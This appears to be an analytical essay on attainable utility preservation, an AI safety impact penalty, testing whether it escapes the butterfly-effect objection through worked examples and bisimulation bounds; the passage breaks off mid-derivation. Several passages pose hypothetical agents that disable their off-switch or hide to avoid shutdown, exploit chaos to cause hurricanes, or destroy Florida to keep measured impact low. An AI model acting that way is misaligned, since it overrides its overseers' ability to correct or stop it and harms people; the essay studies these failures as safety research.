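# Do attainable-utility penalties escape the butterfly-effect objection?

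## The butterfly-effect objection and the attainable-utility penalty

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method in AI safety research for discouraging an AI agent from causing damage that its designers forgot to rule out. The designers supply a set of extra goals, and the agent loses reward whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them. Earlier methods penalized changes to the state of the world. Critics objected that, because of the butterfly effect, nearly every action eventually changes much of the world, so these methods penalize harmless and harmful actions alike. Alex Turner, who invented AUP, held that a penalty on changes in the agent's abilities measures something different. Whether this difference avoids the objection depends on what the extra goals reward and how the penalty calculation accounts for chance.

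Suppose a robot crosses a room and pushes some air aside. Small disturbances in the atmosphere grow. The climate physicist Palmer (2024) repeats the usual illustration, in which a butterfly flaps its wings in Brazil and a tornado forms in Texas a week later. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz modelled such behaviour in 1963 with three coupled equations whose solutions depend extremely sensitively on their starting values. By next month, the robot's walk has changed the weather. People leave home at different times because of the rain, meet different people and have different children. If the robot had smashed everything in the room on its way, it would also have changed the weather and which children were born, but in different ways.

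### States, rewards and side effects

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a task as a Markov decision process, as is usual in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from numerical rewards. A state *s* is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as where the robot and the furniture are. An action *a* is something the agent can do in that state, and one of the actions, written ∅, is to do nothing for a step (the no-op). A transition function gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and a reward function R assigns a number to each state and action. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps counts as 0.99¹⁰, about 0.90, and a reward of 1 on every step forever adds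 up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100.

The long-run worth of an action is its Q-value:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (the average, over possible next states s′, of the largest Q(s′, a′))

An action's Q-value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best the agent can do from the next state. That value is averaged over the possible next states, weighted by probability, so a Q-value is an expectation and not a forecast of one particular future. An agent can learn Q-values by trial and error. After each step, it moves its old estimate towards the reward received plus γ times its highest Q-value estimate for the new state. Turner and colleagues use *attainable utility* to mean the highest expected discounted reward the agent could get if it pursued a given goal from then on.

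Rewards are easy to get wrong. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner of the room, and a vase stands on the straight line there. Daniel Filan puts this case first in *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* (2019) and regards it as the one that any penalty on impact has to get right. If the straight line takes ten steps and the way round the vase takes fourteen (invented numbers, again with γ = 0.99), the straight line is worth 0.904 and the detour 0.869. The robot therefore gains 0.036 by breaking the vase, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. Researchers call such damage a side effect. The designers could add terms for the vase, the carpet and the cat, but sooner or later they will leave something out, so people began to look for a general penalty on impact.

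### A penalty on changed states

The general shape of such a penalty appears in the work of Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. With the symbols changed a little to avoid a clash, it is

U = u − μD

where u scores the task, D measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and μ sets how heavily the movement counts. Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper bound on u and none on the penalty, so that no amount of success at the task can pay for a catastrophe.

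Suppose D compares the world a month from now with the world as it would have been then had the robot stood still. By then the two atmospheres will differ as much as two atmospheres in the same season ever do, and D will have reached its maximum, M, whether the robot walked round the vase or wrecked the room. The scores are u(walk) − μM and u(wreck) − μM, so the penalty cancels when we compare them. Standing still carries no penalty. No choice of μ therefore gets the robot to walk round the vase, because if μM exceeds anything the task can earn, the robot never moves, and if μM is small enough to let it move, it behaves exactly as it would with no penalty.

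The ceiling is an idealisation, since shards of pottery also count as a difference, but they add very little. The atmosphere holds roughly 10⁴⁴ molecules, and a one-kilogram vase has fewer than 10²⁶ atoms. If D counts every particle equally, the vase accounts for less than one part in 10¹⁸ of it, and a μ large enough to protect the vase would make the penalty for disturbing the air with a breath prohibitively large.

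### The objection from 2012 to 2019

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked for mathematical help with this problem in *The mathematics of reduced impact*. He imagined a master AI that writes the code for a second AI and sends it down a wire. A chance event on the wire nearly always lets the code through but occasionally erases it, so there are two sets of possible futures, one with the second AI and one without. Comparing the probability of each exact world across the two sets fails because every exact world either contains the running AI or does not, so its probability is always close to zero in one of the sets.

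Armstrong suggested coarse graining instead. This means taking a huge number of measurements, such as each country's GDP, the sewage pumped through each city and the ticket prices of travelling circuses, then grouping together worlds with similar measurements and asking whether the AI changes the probability of each group. He was already aware of the butterfly effect, and remarked that the species of a single plant in his back garden would alter the positions of atoms in the sun within eight minutes.

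Armstrong also noticed that the order of estimating and subtracting matters, and he wanted the subtraction to come last. If the master AI estimates the chance of a hurricane in some place with the second AI running, estimates it again without, and then subtracts, the result is close to zero, because nobody can foresee where chaos will send the storm. If it instead estimates directly how different the two worlds will be, the result is large, because it can be confident that some hurricane will strike somewhere else, even though it has no idea where.

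Readers disagreed about whether that was enough. In the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that an AI under such a penalty would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel butterfly effects and force the world back towards the course it would otherwise have taken. A later example in the discussion involved an AI that only answers questions. It prints "yes", the reader sneezes, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI notices this and destroys Florida to keep its impact low.

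Another commenter replied that a sneeze does not change the *probability* of a hurricane. If the hurricane depends on a great many small events, such that flipping any one of them flips the result, then someone who is even slightly unsure about many of these events learns almost nothing about the hurricane from knowing one of the others. If there are a thousand other independent events, and the AI is 99% sure of each, then changing one known event shifts the hurricane's probability by 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, less than two parts in a billion.

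That seems right for sneezes. The opposing side then switched to an example that an AI could foresee, in which its answer proves a theorem, the theorem leads to new physics, and the physics leads to a new source of energy. Each step is predictable from what people are like, and the uncertainty does not cancel the effect. By this point the two sides had distinguished chaotic effects from large but foreseeable ones, though neither had conceded.

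Armstrong and Levinstein later wrote that the "fundamental challenge" for low-impact AI is that everything done or not done has an impact. They wrote that it matters little if the atoms of the US president sit slightly to the left of where they would have been. In their harder case, an AI gives a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast on the day of a very close election, and partly for that reason the voter elects Alice instead of Bob. They would not count the breakfast as high impact, because all sorts of minor things could have swung such an election. One of their proposals, which comes close to AUP, takes a large set of utility functions (numerical rankings of outcomes) and requires that learning whether the AI had been switched on make little difference to the expected value of any of them. The remaining step to AUP is to measure how much of each utility an agent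 *could* get if it tried, rather than how much there will be.

In Arbital's 2016 article *Low impact*, Yudkowsky argued that if chaos makes every action incur the maximum penalty, the penalty no longer affects which action the agent picks. The agent may as well exploit the chaos: if its next move will rearrange the whole atmosphere anyway, it incurs no extra penalty by creating a hurricane over a convenient place. Yudkowsky also worried that a weak system might behave carefully throughout its training only because its crude model of the world left most things unconnected to its actions. With a better model, it would discover that its actions affect everything, and it would lose its caution just as it became dangerous. If the penalty counted only foreseeable effects, an agent might release poison freely so long as it did not know who would die.

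Filan restated the objection in 2019, in a discussion of whether impact penalties were worth working on. He argued that any plan that involves switching on a computer to do something important will considerably change the world's trajectory. The computer's waste heat changes how the air moves and then the weather, people waiting for a program to finish do things at different times, and eventually different children are born. Filan could not see how a penalty would handle this unless its designers described the world in nearly the terms people use to judge which worlds are better. Getting those terms would probably take much the same human input as teaching the machine human values, and designers who had taught it those values could drop the penalty. He called this an impression more than a belief. He made the same point with two test cases about a machine that cools a data centre.

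### Turner's answer

Turner published the first version of AUP in 2018, as a doctoral student at Oregon State University. *Towards a New Impact Measure* lists particle positions among the things that impact is not about. Turner takes impact to be change in the ability to achieve goals. A broken vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, and spilt paint with every goal that needs a clean floor, but air that has moved a metre to the left interferes with hardly any goals. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), Turner granted that an event can matter to someone only if it changes something physical, but denied that every physical change matters.

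People presumably care about their own abilities, not a robot's. Turner thought human abilities too complicated to put into a formula and used the agent's as a stand-in. The designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, each a reward function Rᵢ with its own Q-values Qᵢ, and the penalty for an action is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

For each goal, the agent works out how well it could do after taking the action and how well it could do after a step of doing nothing, and adds up the gaps. It then acts on an adjusted reward:

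R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s), with SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

In a small example, the robot stands next to the vase, with a door five steps ahead and a charger five steps behind. There are three auxiliary goals, γ is 0.99, and for simplicity both moves take the robot one step closer to the door.

| Auxiliary goal: 1 per step while… | Q after doing nothing | Q after stepping past the vase | Q after stepping through it |
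|---|---|---|---|
| the vase is whole | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| the robot is at the door | 94.15 | 95.10 | 95.10 |
| the robot is at the charger | 94.15 | 93.21 | 93.21 |

Stepping past the vase has a penalty of 1.89 and stepping through it 100.89. SCALE is 288.3, so the ratios are about 0.007 and 0.35. With λ = 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, breaking the vase lowers the robot's reward by about 0.23, while the shorter route would gain it 0.036. The robot therefore goes around the vase, even with the small penalties on the extra steps. The moved air changes nothing in the table, provided that the weather affects neither the vase nor the robot's path.

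Dividing the penalty by SCALE removes its dependence on the units of the auxiliary rewards, which are arbitrary. Doubling every auxiliary reward doubles both the penalty and SCALE, so their ratio doesn't change. (This version of SCALE requires auxiliary rewards that are never negative.) The division also makes λ easier to interpret. An action that reduces the attainable value of every auxiliary goal to zero has a ratio of exactly 1 and receives a penalty of λ. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, which are small simulated rooms made of squares, reaching the goal square has this effect because it ends the episode. The net reward for finishing is 1 − λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never finishes.

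The formula also follows the order Armstrong wanted, averaging before subtracting. Each Q is an average over possible futures, so weather that the agent cannot predict enters both averages and may cancel out.

Turner and colleagues considered three baselines against which to compare an action's result. The most obvious, the starting state, penalizes the agent for changes that would have happened anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands. The second is the world in which the agent never acted. They describe a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that is carrying it to destruction. Because the vase would have broken without the robot, the robot keeps being penalized while the vase is intact, so after collecting its reward it has reason to put the vase back on the belt. They chose the third baseline, stepwise inaction, which compares acting now with doing nothing now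 and starts afresh at each step. Doing nothing is then never penalized, and the agent is not penalized repeatedly for one act. Starting afresh also helps a little with chaos, because any effect an earlier action had on the weather is present in both of the futures being compared. But the current action is still compared with doing nothing, and those two futures diverge like any others.

A penalty computed only one step ahead can miss delayed harm. Suppose the agent will be switched off in two steps unless it disables the switch, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch now gives 1/(1 − γ). Doing nothing now gives γ/(1 − γ), because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The difference is only 1, even though disabling the switch keeps the agent running forever, which is worth 100 when γ = 0.99. Turner and colleagues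 therefore also tested a version that compares Q-values at the end of two simulations, one of the action followed by a series of no-ops and one of no-ops alone.

Because the formula uses an absolute value, it penalizes the agent for becoming more able to achieve auxiliary goals, as well as less able. A robot that hides in the factory to avoid being shut down can do better on nearly every auxiliary goal than a robot that is off. A penalty on losses alone would not penalize hiding, and the designers would then be unable to correct a mistake in the robot's task.

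### Krakovna's three worries

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, led the work on relative reachability, a rival method that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. In April 2019, in the same discussion as Filan, she listed her doubts about impact penalties in general, including three that relate to chaos, which she treated separately.

Krakovna was most concerned about irrelevant factors. She expected things that nobody cares about, such as heat, convection currents and the positions of air molecules, to dominate the measure in the real world. She gave attainable utility with random goals as an example, since most such goals would reward particular arrangements of air molecules. This directly challenges Turner and colleagues, who drew their auxiliary goals at random in gridworlds that contain no air. An agent that cannot perceive molecules would treat all those arrangements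 as one state, much as people do, but it might also fail to perceive a poisonous gas. Krakovna suspected that no measure could be both useful and wholly free of assumptions about what people value. She did not think this fatal, because designing a good measure only has to be easier than teaching a machine human values in full.

Krakovna's next item was butterfly effects proper. Taking a different route to work may change which people are born, so no action is literally low-impact. People manage this by holding one another responsible only for effects that are easy to predict. But a machine built to the same rule could predict far more than a person can, and it might deliberately cause butterfly effects without being penalized. The easiest solution Krakovna could see was to limit how well the agent models the consequences of its actions, which would also make it less useful.

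Turner asked Filan how the objection squared with AUP's indifference to how one describes the world. Krakovna, siding with Filan, answered that any reasonable description will register which people exist, and that this differs between acting and not acting. Turner thought it was a mistake to talk about separate "effects" at all, and asked what AUP would do in a chaotic world if its only auxiliary goal were for the agent to stay switched on. Filan replied that a choice of reward functions already amounts to a description of the world, and that if this description is too unlike the one people use, the penalty will either forbid everything or fail to stop the harm. He had no central example of that failure when asked for one.

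The remaining worry was that in a chaotic world every action, including inaction, is irreversible, and each branch contains different states. This is a problem for any method that tries to keep particular states reachable, because the exact states of one branch never recur in another. Krakovna thought that abilities could be preserved even when exact states could not. She gave the example of a goal that rewards the presence of vases. Breaking a vase makes that goal harder to satisfy, even if the weather and the people differ in every branch. She expected this kind of chaos to cause no trouble once someone had found a good auxiliary set, meaning one that isn't dominated by things like air molecules.

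## Mathematical analysis when the goals ignore fine detail

In an idealised world, a short proof confirms Krakovna's claim that a good auxiliary set removes the problem of chaos. The proof needs two conditions. First, every auxiliary goal must give the same reward in all the microstates (complete descriptions of the world) that make up one macrostate (a group of microstates treated as the same). Second, the action must not change the chances of moving between macrostates. When both conditions hold, the action incurs no penalty, even if it rearranges every molecule in the sky.

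### When the penalty is exactly zero

The mathematics comes from work on shrinking decision problems that are too large to solve. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, start from a definition of when two states are equivalent, or *bisimilar*. Whatever action the agent takes, both states must yield the same immediate reward and the same probability of landing in each class of equivalent states. If the classes are macrostates, then for any two microstates s and s′ in the same macrostate, every action a and every macrostate D,

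R(s, a) = R(s′, a) and P(D | s, a) = P(D | s′, a)

With no steps left, every state is worth 0. With one step left, a state is worth the best immediate reward available there, which is the same throughout a macrostate. With two steps left, it is worth the best sum of an immediate reward and γ times the average one-step value of the next state. The one-step values depend only on the macrostate, and the chance of reaching each macrostate is the same from s as from s′, so the two-step values match as well. The same argument applies to any number of steps. As the number of steps grows, these values converge to the attainable utility, which therefore also depends only on the macrostate and can be written V(D).

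For one auxiliary goal, the gap between acting and doing nothing is then

Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅) = [R(s, a) − R(s, ∅)] + γ × Σ_D [P(D | s, a) − P(D | s, ∅)] × V(D)

The first bracket is zero if the goal's reward depends only on the state, not on the agent's action. The brackets inside the sum are zero if the action leads to each macrostate with the same probability as the no-op does. Each goal's gap is then zero, and so is the AUP penalty, which adds up the sizes of these gaps. This holds even if the action and the no-op lead to completely different microstates, because microstates don't appear in the formula.

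### A thousand weather bits and one vase

In an invented world, 1,000 bits record whether it is raining in each of 1,000 towns, and one more bit records whether a vase is whole. This world has 2¹⁰⁰¹ microstates, about 2 × 10³⁰¹. At each step the weather changes as if by tossing 1,000 fair coins, and any difference in the robot's actions leads to a different set of tosses. The vase stays whole until the robot breaks it, and nothing can mend it.

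If the robot walks round the vase, about 500 weather bits differ from the world in which it stood still, because each has an even chance of differing. If it breaks the vase, about 501 bits differ. Chance alone shifts the count by about 16 either way, so in 47% of comparisons the robot that breaks the vase gets the lower count.

Now give the robot one auxiliary goal, which pays 1 for every step on which the vase is whole, with γ = 0.9. The 2¹⁰⁰¹ microstates fall into two macrostates, "whole" and "broken". A whole vase is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and a broken one 0, so attainable utility stays at 10 after the robot walks round the vase and falls to 0 after it breaks the vase, whatever the weather. (The Q-values in the penalty also count the current step, on which the vase is still whole, so they are 10 and 1 and the penalty for breaking is 9.)

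Other measures do worse in this world, for different reasons. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) separate a penalty into a baseline and a measure of deviation from it. Two of their measures use the *reachability* of one state from another, which is the average, under the best policy, of γ raised to the number of steps needed to get there. Unreachability is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all states. The table applies the simplest versions of these measures to the invented world, with doing nothing as the baseline.

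| Measure | After walking round the vase | After breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bits that differ | about 500 | about 501 |
| Unreachability of the baseline state | 1, to 300 decimal places | 1 |
| Relative reachability, exact microstates | about 5 × 10⁻³⁰² | about 5 × 10⁻³⁰¹ |
| Relative reachability, "whole" and "broken" only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Change in attainable utility for "vase whole" | 0 | 10 |

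Unreachability is close to its maximum after either action, because the robot has almost no chance of seeing the same thousand bits again. Relative reachability over exact microstates puts the two actions in the right order, but a designer would have to multiply the penalty by something like 10³⁰¹ for the difference to affect the agent's choice. An agent could not learn the penalty either. Krakovna and colleagues estimated reachability from transitions the agent had already seen, assuming a deterministic world, and here hardly any transition happens twice. Relative reachability works well once somebody groups the microstates by the condition of the vase. So the protection against chaos in this example comes from the grouping, not from anything particular to attainable utility.

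### Detail, chance and adaptation

Three things can keep chaotic differences out of an attainable-utility penalty: the goal may not depend on fine detail, the calculation averages over chance, and the agent can adapt its later actions. In the vase example, the first was enough. Even a robot that could foresee all thousand bits would incur no penalty for walking round the vase, because no weather could affect the goal.

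Averaging matters when the weather can affect the vase. Suppose someone leaves a window open, and there is a 10% chance that a storm will break the vase on one particular day next month. The robot's walk may determine whether the storm comes, but it does not change the 10% probability. On that day, the vase goal is worth 10 if the vase survives and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 9 whether the robot walks or stands still, and the penalty is zero. If a designer instead compared pairs of actual futures, one with the walk and one without, and averaged the gaps afterwards, the storm would occur in exactly one of the two futures 18% of the time, and the robot would receive a penalty of 1.8 for a harmless walk.

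An agent's ability to adapt can remove differences in attainable utility that remain after averaging over chance. Suppose the weather floods one of two doors, and an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 10 if the robot is outside on the next step. A robot that sees the water uses the dry door and gets 0.9 × 10 = 9 in either case, while a robot committed to the left door gets 9 if that door is dry and 0 if it is flooded. If the robot knew in advance which door its walk would cause to flood, there would be no chance to average over, but the attainable utility would still be 9 either way. *Towards a New Impact Measure* includes this ability to adapt in its definition of attainable utility, which alternates between averaging over what the agent may observe and choosing the best next action.

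The flooded doors also show that bisimilarity is sufficient but not necessary for equal attainable utility. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) gives an example of two states with the same optimal value but different best actions. Bisimilarity compares states action by action, "go left" with "go left", so it treats these two as different even though the agent can do equally well from both. The agent cannot always adapt, however, since no later action can restore a vase that the storm has broken.

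For the weather, AUP adds little that is new, because coarse graining already removes chaotic differences in the same way. One version by Armstrong and Levinstein groups similar worlds into cells, and the penalty is the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any cell. If the cells are "whole" and "broken", walking past the vase scores 0 and breaking it scores 1. With the open window, the scores are 0 and 0.9. Armstrong and Levinstein remark that chaos makes their task easier, because an AI that cannot predict a variable will assign it similar probabilities whether or not it is switched on, and this helps to separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones.

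In the invented world, Armstrong and Levinstein's method can fail to penalize breaking the vase. They wanted millions or billions of variables, so that a clever AI could not cause changes that none of them recorded. But if the cells record all thousand weather bits as well as the vase, each possible weather has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. Breaking the vase changes no single cell's probability by more than that, so the penalty is effectively zero. Adding up the changes over all the cells would restore the penalty, and Armstrong and Levinstein did allow for softer versions of the formula. An auxiliary goal about the vase avoids the problem because it adds together all the weathers in which the vase is whole. AUP also takes account of what the agent could still do, which a comparison of likely outcomes leaves out.

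### Does chaos leave the odds alone?

The zero-penalty result assumes that disturbing the air changes which storms occur but not how likely they are. There is good reason to believe something close to this. In *Predictability*, the talk behind the story of the butterfly and the tornado, Lorenz (1972) noted that if a flap can start a tornado, it can equally well prevent one. He proposed that over the years tiny disturbances don't change the frequency of tornadoes and at most change their sequence.

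Park's *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, a paper in the philosophy of science, explains how a tornado can depend on a butterfly's flap even though its probability does not. "The butterfly flaps" describes a range of slightly different movements, each of which leads to a different future. Chaos stretches and folds this set of futures until it spreads through all the possible weathers, like ink through water. The set for "the butterfly does not flap" spreads in the same way, and eventually the same fraction of each set contains a tornado. Park gives the rest of the atmosphere exact values and leaves only the flap imprecise. A robot could therefore know the position of every air molecule and still get equal probabilities, as long as it didn't know exactly how its own arm would move.

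The result would fail if the agent knew the fine detail too. A fully specified microstate in a deterministic world has one future, so the probability of the storm is either 0 or 1, and taking a step may switch it from one to the other. With the open window, a perfect forecaster would find a gap of 10 for 18% of harmless walks. In half of these cases the walk would prevent the storm, and the absolute value in the formula would penalize that as well. Krakovna worried that machines might predict far more than people can, and prediction that was very much better would bring back part of the butterfly problem. Park puts the timescale on which the weather becomes chaotic at about 14 days, and for a double pendulum at about 5 seconds.

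Over any finite time, the two probabilities are only nearly equal. Turner conceded something similar in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, where he expected most actions to shift the chance of the agent's being shut down by at least a minuscule amount, through noise if nothing else. Strict bisimilarity is no help with near misses, since, as *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out, any difference in reward, however small, puts two states in different classes. Ferns and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance. In the form used by *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025), it is

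d(s, s′) = the largest value, over actions, of |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + γ × W

Here W measures how much probability must move between states, and how far, to turn one set of next-state probabilities into the other. It is the smallest possible total of each amount moved times the distance it moves. The definition refers to itself but has exactly one solution. Ferns and colleagues proved, by much the same induction as before, that the attainable utilities of two states differ by at most the distance between them.

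A cruder bound is easier to calculate. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the macrostate, but fine detail can change the probability of any group of next macrostates by up to δ on every step. The attainable utilities of two microstates in the same macrostate then differ by at most γδ/(1 − γ)². With δ = 0.0001, this bound is 0.009 out of a possible 10 when γ = 0.9, about 1 out of 100 when γ = 0.99, and about 100 out of 1,000 when γ = 0.999. As the agent becomes more farsighted, the bound grows from about 0.1% to about 10% of the maximum. This worst case is very pessimistic because it requires the detail to shift the probabilities in the same direction on every step forever. If the robot's walk shifts the vase's chance of surviving one storm from 0.900 to 0.899 and has no other effect, the gap is 0.01 out of 10. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*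 (2026) proves similar bounds without discounting, for problems with a finite total reward and for relative values in problems where an agent is scored by its average reward.

### Getting back to where you were

The best-known guarantee for AUP takes another route, and chaos blocks it. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, consider two states that the agent can travel between with certainty, in k₁ steps one way and k₂ steps the other. Their Proposition 1 says that for *every* goal with rewards between 0 and 1, however strange,

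|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ (1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ), where k is the larger of k₁ and k₂

To see why, suppose that the agent is in s and that s′ has a higher value. The agent can reach s′ in k₁ steps, at worst earning no reward on the way. So V(s) is at least γ^k₁ × V(s′), and since V(s′) cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), the difference V(s′) − V(s) is at most (1 − γ^k₁)/(1 − γ). The same reasoning applies when s has the higher value.

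With γ = 0.9, the limit is 1 if the agent can return in one step, 1.9 for two steps, 6.5 for ten and 9.95 for fifty. No two states can differ by more than 10 anyway, so the proposition is informative about pushing a crate one square but adds very little for a fifty-step detour. Turner and colleagues use it to argue that AUP only lightly penalizes actions that are easy to reverse. A designer can rely on the proposition without knowing anything about the auxiliary goals, which makes it attractive if the goals are random.

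But the agent has to be able to return to the *same state*, with certainty, within a fixed number of steps. In a chaotic world, it can push the crate back, but the clouds will still be different. Relaxing the requirement of certainty doesn't help in practice. If the return takes a random number of steps, the average of γ raised to that number replaces γᵏ in the argument. This average is the reachability defined by Krakovna and colleagues, so the limit becomes unreachability divided by 1 − γ. For two microstates of the thousand-bit world with the vase whole, the limit is 10 minus roughly 10⁻²⁹⁹, effectively 10.

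None of this shows that the penalty is large. Walking round the vase has a penalty of zero even though the robot will never see the old microstate again. The proposition cannot establish that zero penalty, because it covers every possible goal, including those that reward one exact arrangement of clouds. If the auxiliary goals ignore the clouds and the other conditions for zero penalty hold, one can apply the proposition to macrostates, and a crate back in its old place counts as a return. So in a chaotic world, the guarantee that was supposed to hold for arbitrary goals requires someone to choose goals that ignore the right details.

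### Errors in the estimates

The analysis so far concerns the true attainable utilities, but an agent has only estimates of them. The errors in those estimates do not cancel as the effects of the weather do.

Suppose that acting and doing nothing have exactly the same attainable utility for some goal, and that the agent's two estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. The average size of a normal variable with mean zero, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The expected penalty is therefore

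√2 × √(2/π) × σ = 2σ/√π ≈ 1.13σ

although the true penalty is zero. The errors are as likely to be positive as negative, but the absolute value turns both kinds into a cost. Doing nothing escapes this cost, because the agent then subtracts an estimate from itself. Estimation error thus pushes the agent towards standing still.

Adding more auxiliary goals does not reduce the average scaled penalty, because the penalty and SCALE, the total by which the formula divides it, grow together. If σ is a tenth of each goal's value, the ratio averages 0.113 for each step other than a no-op, and with λ = 0.67 that reduces the robot's reward by 0.076 per step. In the earlier example, the route around the vase took fourteen steps and was worth 0.869. If the errors were independent at each step, the false penalties would total about 0.99, so the robot would do better to stay where it was. With errors of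 1%, they would total 0.1, and the robot would take the route.

Large errors can also hide real damage. If there are thirty auxiliary goals, each worth 10, and only one concerns the vase, then with σ = 1 a harmless step has an average penalty of 34, give or take about 5. Breaking the vase adds about 8. The robot would usually detect the difference, but not reliably.

This is also how the butterfly effect can return after averaging has removed it. Suppose the robot estimates attainable utility by simulating the storm and the open window, and each simulation gives 10 or 0, with a standard deviation of 3. If it runs one simulation for walking and one for standing still, the average false penalty is 1.8, the same as if it had compared actual futures. A hundred simulations of each reduce the false penalty to about 0.34, and ten thousand to about 0.034. Statisticians often reduce such errors by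 using the same random numbers in both sets of simulations, so that chance affects both alike. Chaos removes much of this benefit, because the robot's first movement makes two otherwise identical simulated atmospheres diverge.

An agent that learns by trial and error faces the same problem. The designer chooses how far each new result moves the old estimate, and in their 2019 gridworlds Turner and colleagues by default let it replace the old estimate completely. That is sensible in a deterministic world, where the agent can learn everything about a transition by observing it once. In a world with storms, the agent's estimate of the average would reflect only what happened last time, so it would have to adjust its estimates more gradually and gather much more experience.

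The expected false penalty is smaller if the two errors are positively correlated. With correlation ρ, it is 1.13σ × √(1 − ρ), or about 0.36σ when ρ is 0.9. For instance, a single neural network that overrates a whole situation may overrate acting and doing nothing by nearly the same amount. Turner and colleagues suggested in 2020 that the agent could directly learn the advantage of each action over inaction, instead of learning separate Q-values. Each goal would then have only one error, which might be small because the agent would no longer have to estimate the total value of the situation. Taking the absolute value would still turn that error into an average penalty of 0.80 times the error's standard deviation whenever the true difference was zero.

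## Mathematical analysis when random goals depend on fine detail

Someone has to decide which details the auxiliary goals should ignore, but Turner hoped that the designers of an advanced agent could skip that decision. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he thought it plausible that they could use a random set of goals. This proposal is open to the worry Krakovna raised in the 2019 discussion, *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, that random goals would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules.

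Krakovna gave no calculation, but one is easy in the thousand-bit world, where 2¹⁰⁰⁰ microstates contain a whole vase and another 2¹⁰⁰⁰ contain a broken one. Suppose a designer draws a reward for each microstate independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The average reward is almost exactly 1/2 both for microstates with a whole vase and for those with a broken one, and the two averages typically differ by about 10⁻¹⁵¹. If two microstates differ only in whether it is raining in one town, their rewards differ by 1/3 on average. Almost all the variation in reward therefore comes from the weather, as she expected.

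Filan's dilemma was that goals so unlike human concepts would make the penalty either forbid everything or miss real harm. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, similarly thought it would be hard for any impact penalty to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do something useful.

Which half of Filan's dilemma applies to random goals depends on whether the agent can foresee microstates and whether it can steer towards the ones it wants. The calculations below draw each microstate's reward independently from a uniform distribution with mean μ = 0.5 and standard deviation σ = 0.289. Except where stated, they assume that no microstate recurs. No computer could store 2¹⁰⁰¹ rewards, but a program could compute each one when needed with a hash function, which turns any description into a number that looks random.

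### An agent that cannot foresee microstates

An agent that knows the odds of rain but not the coming weather has to average over the microstates. Each future step is then worth about 1/2 under every goal, so attainable utility is about 0.5/(1 − γ), or 125 when γ = 0.996, whether the robot stands still, walks round the vase or breaks it.

Walking round the vase leaves the odds of every microstate unchanged, so its penalty is zero. Breaking the vase moves the robot to the other half of the microstates, and the ratio of penalty to SCALE is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. The penalty ranks the two actions correctly, but the difference is too small to be useful. An agent that estimated the averages from a million simulated weathers would make errors of about 0.0003.

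The same goes for a flood or a poisoned reservoir, provided that the world afterwards passes through as many unpredictable microstates as before. The ratio would reach 3% only if a disaster left the world moving among as few as about 250 microstates. If the disaster froze the world in a single microstate for ever, the ratio would be 50%, because a random reward differs from 1/2 by 1/4 on average. Switching the agent off would give a ratio of 100% if the goals give no reward afterwards. So the penalty avoids the butterfly-effect objection here, but it misses nearly every disaster that leaves the agent running.

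Turner (2022) proved two relevant results in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. If the designer draws goals from a continuous distribution over state rewards, the expected penalty is exactly zero only when acting and doing nothing lead to each state with the same probability. A real robot's walk is very unlikely to meet that condition exactly, though the penalty could still be far too small to matter. Turner also proved that the expected penalty is never larger than the one a designer would get by sampling pairs of actual next states, one state for each action, and averaging the gaps between them. For an agent without foresight, the difference between the two penalties is enormous.

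### An agent that foresees but cannot steer

Suppose a machine predicts every microstate perfectly but makes only one choice, such as whether to open a valve, and can only watch afterward. If it opens the valve, the world passes through one sequence of microstates, with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. If it doesn't, the world passes through another sequence that shares no microstate with the first.

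For one goal, the attainable utility after the choice is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, since there is nothing left to optimize. Over all the goals a designer might draw, its mean is μ/(1 − γ). Independent variances add, so its variance is σ²(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …), which is σ²/(1 − γ²). The difference between the two sequences has twice that variance. It is the sum of many small independent terms, so it is roughly normal, and its average size is √(2/π) times its standard deviation:

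average gap ≈ (2/√π) × σ/√(1 − γ²)

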